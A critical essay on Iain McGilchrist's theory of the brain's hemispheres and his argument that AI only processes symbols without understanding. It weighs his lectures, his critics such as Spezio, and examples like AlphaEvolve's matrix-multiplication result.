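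McGilchrist also says that his case needs only a strong tendency, which a few exceptions don't refute, just as tall women don't refute the claim that men are taller than women. If a metaphor activates the left hemisphere, he says, it may have been a stale one. When one study used novel metaphors and still found no special role for the right hemisphere, he objected that they were word pairs without a context. Each defence is legitimate, and he may well be right about the word pairs, but together they make it unclear what evidence would count against him.

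His worst defence is to treat disagreement as a symptom, which lets him count any criticism as support for his theory. He describes the cognitive science establishment as rigid, narrowly focused and unaware of what it is missing, and says it is strikingly like some of his patients. He adds that Spezio does nothing to persuade him that he is wrong about the culture.

Still, McGilchrist says a critic could prove him wrong by reviewing the whole literature as thoroughly as he has and reaching a different conclusion. This is a real standard, but a very demanding one, since his book has thousands of notes.

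Researchers could also run easier tests. They could give patients new metaphors in a proper context, after agreeing with McGilchrist that the metaphors are fresh enough. If patients with left-sided damage did worse, even after allowing for their general trouble with language, that would count against him. Researchers could also repeat his survey of delusions with tests that don't require speech. Or they could study left-handers, about 30 percent of whom, by Corballis's figures, do not have the usual left-sided language. If the traits McGilchrist assigns to each hemisphere belong together, people with language on the right should have the left hemisphere's other usual traits there too.

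Watts also suggests that readers can treat the theory as being about two modes of thinking and leave out the hemispheres. Many psychologists believe in two modes of some kind. But McGilchrist uses evidence from brain damage to argue that one mode is more reliable than the other, and anyone who leaves out the hemispheres needs another argument for that claim.

### From the brain to Western history

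McGilchrist makes three claims, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the next. The first is that the hemispheres differ, which is true, and he deserves credit for saying so when many scientists had lost interest. The second is that all the differences reduce to two kinds of attention. This is a bold hypothesis with some good evidence for it, mostly from vision and animal behaviour, and some against it. The third is that the differences explain the history of the West, a much larger claim that has almost no direct support from brain science.

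Reviewers of *The Master and His Emissary* tended to notice the gap between the science and the book's conclusions. The historian of medicine W. F. Bynum, in the Times Literary Supplement, knew of no better account of the current science of brain function. The Economist thought that the second half of the book had lost its connection to that science. In Literary Review in December 2009, the philosopher A. C. Grayling praised the writing and the learning, but said that the findings of brain science were "nowhere near fine-grained enough yet" to support such large conclusions about psychology and culture. That still seems right, because specialists who can't agree on which hemisphere processes the phrase "caffeine bullet" can't say which one was behind the Reformation.

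One commentator objected that facts about the hemispheres could not explain the rise of Calvinism. "Of course not", McGilchrist replies in *A response to commentators*, adding that he never meant to explain history in that sense. He says that many things led to the Reformation, but once it came, it had a recognisable pattern, which he also sees in people who disregard what the right hemisphere could show them. He compares this to travel, where a person is free to choose Iceland over Indonesia but cannot choose the climate on arrival.

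The philosopher John Cottingham, a sympathetic commentator, asked how much the brain adds to the argument of *The Master and His Emissary*. McGilchrist's best reply is that nobody would have guessed which traits go together without the neurology. He says that unreasonable optimism, literalism and a preoccupation with body parts seem unrelated until one learns that all of them are associated with the left hemisphere.

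That reply at least suggests a way to check the history. If the neurology identifies an unexpected group of traits, those traits should rise and fall together from one century to the next, and historians who had never heard of the theory should be able to see the pattern. McGilchrist, by contrast, chose his periods and works of art knowing what he hoped to find in them.

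## How did he come to speak about AI, and does his argument hold?

On 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, McGilchrist gave a 25-minute keynote at World Summit AI, a large annual conference in Amsterdam for technology companies, investors and researchers. According to Channel McGilchrist's *AI World Summit 2022*, he drew on *The Matter with Things*. Few people outside the field had yet talked to a modern chatbot, so he was applying his existing theory to AI.

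He told the conference that its subject was "artificial information-processing", not artificial intelligence. In Psybertron's *McGilchrist & Natural Information Processing*, a sympathetic blogger objected that living things process information too, so the word "artificial" hides something that brains and computers may share. A reader who had watched the video thought it odd that he made this correction "with no explanation".

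Mind Matters (2024) noted that he reworked the lecture into an essay, *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, for the March 2024 issue of First Things, an American religious magazine. ChatGPT was famous by then, but he doesn't mention it or large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train on vast amounts of text. His most detailed example of everyday life with computers is the automated helpline that sends callers round in circles and then reports, "Oops, something went wrong".

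His talks then became more religious. In *Raging against the machine*, an October 2024 interview for The Tablet (Frymann Rouch, 2024), he said that the opposite of life is mechanism, not death. He also said that people who think of themselves as machine-like lose their humility, and compared their pride to Lucifer's. He was about to speak on "the triumph of the machine" at the Royal Institution in London. On 18 December 2025 the icon carver Jonathan Pageau released a conversation with him, *Artificial Intelligence, Possession, and Mental Illness*, whose topics included the dangers of "alien intelligence". In the 2026 Boyle Lecture he made AI part of an argument about God and explained why he denies that AI is intelligent.

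On 9 May 2026 Ralston College, where McGilchrist is Chancellor, held a one-day symposium in Savannah, *AI and the Battle for the Soul*. He gave the first and last lectures. Pageau lectured on whom AI serves, and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram held a public conversation with McGilchrist. Wolfram sees the world as computation and searches for simple rules beneath its complexity. McGilchrist argued that reality exceeds computation, and that consciousness depends on having a body and taking part in the world. Ralston College describes the exchange as "less a debate than an encounter" and reports no concession from either man.

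The college released the recordings in July. UnHerd's *Can AI rival the human soul?* (2026) advertised an evening with McGilchrist at Conway Hall in London on 24 September. The announcement calls AI a new form of "consciousness", and McGilchrist would presumably have wanted to keep the quotation marks.

### The argument

McGilchrist's argument starts from a similarity between computers and the brain's left hemisphere. In First Things he writes that the left hemisphere "manipulates tokens or symbols for aspects of experience", while the right is in touch with experience itself, including the body, the deeper emotions and everything people leave unsaid. A computer also works on symbols. A chatbot has processed the word "thirst" many thousands of times but has never been thirsty. He therefore thinks AI replicates the functions of the left hemisphere, with no right hemisphere to test its theories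 against experience.

In the Boyle Lecture, he also says the left hemisphere calculates faster and more accurately than the right but is worse at estimating what the answer should be, which suggests that it doesn't understand what it is doing. (Someone who understands a restaurant bill notices when the total is ten times too large.) He thinks AI is also fast but doesn't understand what it is doing.

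McGilchrist uses the history of words to explain what he thinks AI lacks. "Intelligence" comes from Latin words for reading between, and the "under" in "understanding" once meant "among", as the German *unter* still can. He argues that to understand is therefore to place oneself among other people and possibilities and to see what somebody implies, which requires a body. In discussing the suggestion that AI could have spiritual intelligence, he adds that it lacks love, suffering and an awareness of approaching death, which he calls sources of human meaning. According to Ralston College's summary of his first Savannah lecture, he also stressed that much of intelligence is unconscious or procedural, so nobody could write it all down.

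He also ranks values, following the German philosopher Max Scheler, from utility and power at the bottom to the sacred at the top. He believes the left hemisphere can see the higher values only from outside, as means to something useful, and he says the same is true of AI. In his view, AI gives people power without making them wiser, which he compares to "putting machine guns in the hands of toddlers".

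This last claim doesn't follow from the others. Even if a machine only handles symbols, its owners can use it for kind or cruel purposes, and McGilchrist himself hopes some will use it to clean up the seas.

His comparison with schizophrenia concerns the people who use the machines. He writes that some patients see a world in fragments and take other people for robots or zombies. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing described a man who saw his wife as a machine. When she laughed at his jokes, he took the laugh as proof that she was only producing a conditioned response. McGilchrist fears that people will come to see one another this way if the mechanical processes of AI become the standard for human behaviour. He calls the belief that machines could become sentient the "obverse" of the belief that humans are machines.

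The story is chilling because nothing the wife could have done would have changed the man's mind. But it doesn't show that a scientist who thinks of the brain as a machine has anything like his illness. Such a scientist can believe that his wife's laugh has physical causes and also that she found the joke funny. A belief in sentient machines doesn't require a low view of people either, and somebody who grows fond of a chatbot has, if anything, the opposite problem to Laing's patient. McGilchrist also attributes schizophrenia to an overactive left hemisphere, but the large studies of brain structure do little to support this.

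### "Known procedures"

His easiest claim to check comes from the Boyle Lecture, where he said that AI can carry out "known procedures" far faster than people can, but that this has nothing to do with intelligence or understanding. That description, which fits a pocket calculator, was already out of date for AI when he gave the lecture.

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut that needs 49 and also works on larger matrices, by cutting them into blocks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a shortcut of the same kind that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, other software scores each version,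 and the best ones go into the next round.

Nobody had given AlphaEvolve this procedure, because nobody knew it. The procedure was what the AI produced.

The announcement came before the Boyle Lecture, and McGilchrist's sentence is false as a claim about what machines can produce. He could still defend it as a claim about the individual steps a machine carries out, since a language model runs by long sequences of multiplications and additions, which engineers know exactly how to do. That claim is true, but it puts no clear limit on what the machine can find. Wolfram's search for simple rules beneath complex things is relevant here, because a process can follow known rules at every step and still produce a result nobody expected.

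He seems to have half-accepted this. In the 2024 essay he says AI "might help us devise ways" of reducing pollution, which would take more than carrying out existing methods quickly.

The picture of AI as a follower of explicit rules fits an older kind of system. In an excerpt from his book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that in 1983 he assumed, like most people in AI, that somebody would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Nobody does this for a language model. It begins training with nothing like a dictionary and learns how words relate from the other words they appear with. Such a model works mostly from context, which McGilchrist assigns to the right hemisphere.

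Spezio, the neuroscientist who attacked the Boyle Lecture, similarly complains that McGilchrist ignores how developers build current systems and describes machines that match none of them. He names three stages. In pretraining, a model adjusts billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text. In post-training, developers reward it for certain answers, such as those that people prefer or that solve a mathematical problem correctly. In inference, somebody uses the finished model, which can do more computation on a hard question before it answers.

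Spezio doesn't explain why these details would change the conclusion, and McGilchrist could reply that all three stages consist of work on symbols. But the details do weaken his claim that AI is "self-referring and hermetic", unable to reach outside its own system. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again has learned something from outside, though not much. If McGilchrist objects that the error message is only another symbol, he has to explain why the nerve impulses that reach the brain from the eye are different. He would probably say that they belong to a living body with something at stake. That is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on which hemisphere receives the impulses.

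### The inch and infinity

McGilchrist has a general answer to all evidence of progress. He says that however closely people simulate reality, they are no nearer to achieving it. He compares this to an inch stretched to trillions of miles, which is still no closer to infinity.

The mathematics is right, in that an infinite distance remains however far one has gone. But the analogy helps only if the gap between AI and understanding is infinite, which is the point in dispute. Many gaps are finite, and a child who learns ten words a day does get closer to an adult's vocabulary. McGilchrist also says that a simulation may approach reality "asymptotically", which doesn't fit the analogy. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 approaches 1 asymptotically, and it gets as close to 1 as one likes without reaching it.

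McGilchrist could reasonably argue that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet, however detailed the simulation. But a computer that simulates addition really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. He needs to show that understanding is like the storm rather than the addition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) takes up part of this argument in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, arguing that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He doesn't need McGilchrist's theory of the hemispheres for that. But his thesis is about consciousness, and a system might lack all experience and still be very good at working out what people mean.

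McGilchrist's metaphysics makes his argument about AI harder to defend. If consciousness pervades the cosmos, as he believes, it pervades data centres too. He could say that the experience in a chip never adds up to a single mind, but then he needs to explain why it does in an animal. Pointing to the animal's living body names the difference without explaining why it matters.

### Performance and understanding

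Spezio also objects that McGilchrist uses etymology to decide what intelligence is. Psychologists define intelligence by specifying and measuring it, and they revise their definitions as they learn more. Spezio cites a statement of what they agreed on in 1996, and says that nobody can rule out machine intelligence with "a Latin gloss". He is right, because the origin of a word doesn't establish the nature of the thing it names. "Muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse".

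The gloss also helps McGilchrist less than he thinks. If intelligence means reading between the lines, then researchers can test machines for it. Chatbots can often do it in ordinary cases. A chatbot told about the guest who says "It's hot in here" will usually suggest opening a window. A proper test would need fresh examples, because a model may have read the published ones and discussions of what they mean. In *Episode 648* of the unSILOed Podcast, in May 2026, McGilchrist said that science is "entirely metaphorical". If so, he needs to explain how a machine that cannot understand metaphor can contribute anything new to science.

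Two people replied to Spezio on the website of the International Society for Science and Religion. The society's president, Niels Henrik Gregersen, said that individual scholars make such claims and the society does not. Fraser Watts defended the brain theory. Neither addressed Spezio's points about AI, so someone still needs to make the best defense of McGilchrist's case, which is that performing well is not the same as understanding.

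Psychologists designed their tests for people. When a student explains a proof well, we infer that she could also spot a flawed version or explain why the proof matters, because in people these abilities usually go together. They may not go together in a machine, which may have reached the same answer by a method that fails in a slightly different case. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this. McGilchrist is well placed to make the point, having spent his career on patients who do some things perfectly and fail at others that seem inseparable from them. He writes that the left hemisphere, left to itself, "makes stuff up when it doesn't know what it's talking about". Chatbots do something similar when they invent references, though the causes are probably quite different.

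This reply is a sound warning, but it doesn't prove that AI never understands anything, because we find out whether an ability is shallow by varying the task and seeing where the ability fails. If McGilchrist would accept the results of such tests, his claim is about current systems and could turn out false. If he would accept no results at all, no test could refute his claim, but it also wouldn't predict anything that AI will be unable to do.

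Mathematicians have recently drawn a similar distinction in the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that more than 4,000 people have signed. A comment among the declaration's *Signatories* quotes it as describing problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

McGilchrist could reasonably quote this line, because it implies that a correct answer isn't all that matters. But the line is about the purpose of research. A proof that no human can follow doesn't add to human understanding, whether or not the machine understood it. So the declaration doesn't show that AI lacks understanding, let alone that it resembles a left hemisphere.

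### Do his fears need the hemispheres?

Most of McGilchrist's fears in First Things are social. He thinks people who rely on machines will lose their skills, and asks how they would manage in a war or a long power failure. As employers replace staff with cheaper software, some people will lose their jobs and everyone will have less daily contact with other people. Governments will be able to watch what people buy, whom they meet and even their facial expressions, which he says already happens in China. If a bad regime had AI strong enough to crush all resistance, its tyranny might never end. He also opposes cyborgs, saying that the best way to destroy humanity would be to hybridise it with machines.

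Almost none of this depends on the brain. A worker who stops practising a skill will lose it, whichever hemisphere it relied on. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) classifies technologies by whether they enhance, replace or harmfully displace human mental work, and this scheme covers the loss of skills without mentioning hemispheres. Interviewed in *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor discusses a similar danger, that people will stop trying. The fear of permanent tyranny rests on the political observation that past dictators needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse, while a dictator with capable enough machines would need fewer of them.

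McGilchrist's fears about surveillance and job loss don't depend on his claim that AI lacks understanding. If he is wrong and AI can understand people deeply, he has more reason to worry, because such a system would be better at watching people and at doing their jobs.

His objection to cyborgs depends on his wider philosophy. He calls the aim of creating them evil, though not the people who pursue it, because he thinks it degrades our idea of what a human life is for. But many people already have pacemakers or cochlear implants and seem no less human for it, so he would need to say where the harm begins.

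His argument about moral decisions partly holds. He says that every decision affecting people is a moral one, that every human situation is unique, and that goodness takes "virtuous minds, not merely following rules". This is a good reason to have a person decide whether a child goes into care, but a weaker reason to have one decide every parking fine. People also often want officials to follow rules, because officials with discretion may favour their friends.

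McGilchrist supports some uses of AI. He thinks it could be "an enormous help" in repairing the damage that industry has done to nature, perhaps with cleaner ways of generating power. He hopes it will solve specific technical problems in medicine, and he is glad for machines to take over drudgery. Otherwise he wants AI kept "as far as possible out of our daily lives". He also wants institutions to monitor people less, give them more time, and stop asking scholars how many papers they have published recently.

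This is advice about how to live and run a college, and he proposes no law or treaty in the essay. He does not appear to have backed any open letter on AI either, including the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Individuals can keep AI out of their daily lives up to a point, but they can't opt out of a government's cameras or an employer's software on their own. He offers little response to the fears he describes most vividly beyond the hope that people will grow wiser.
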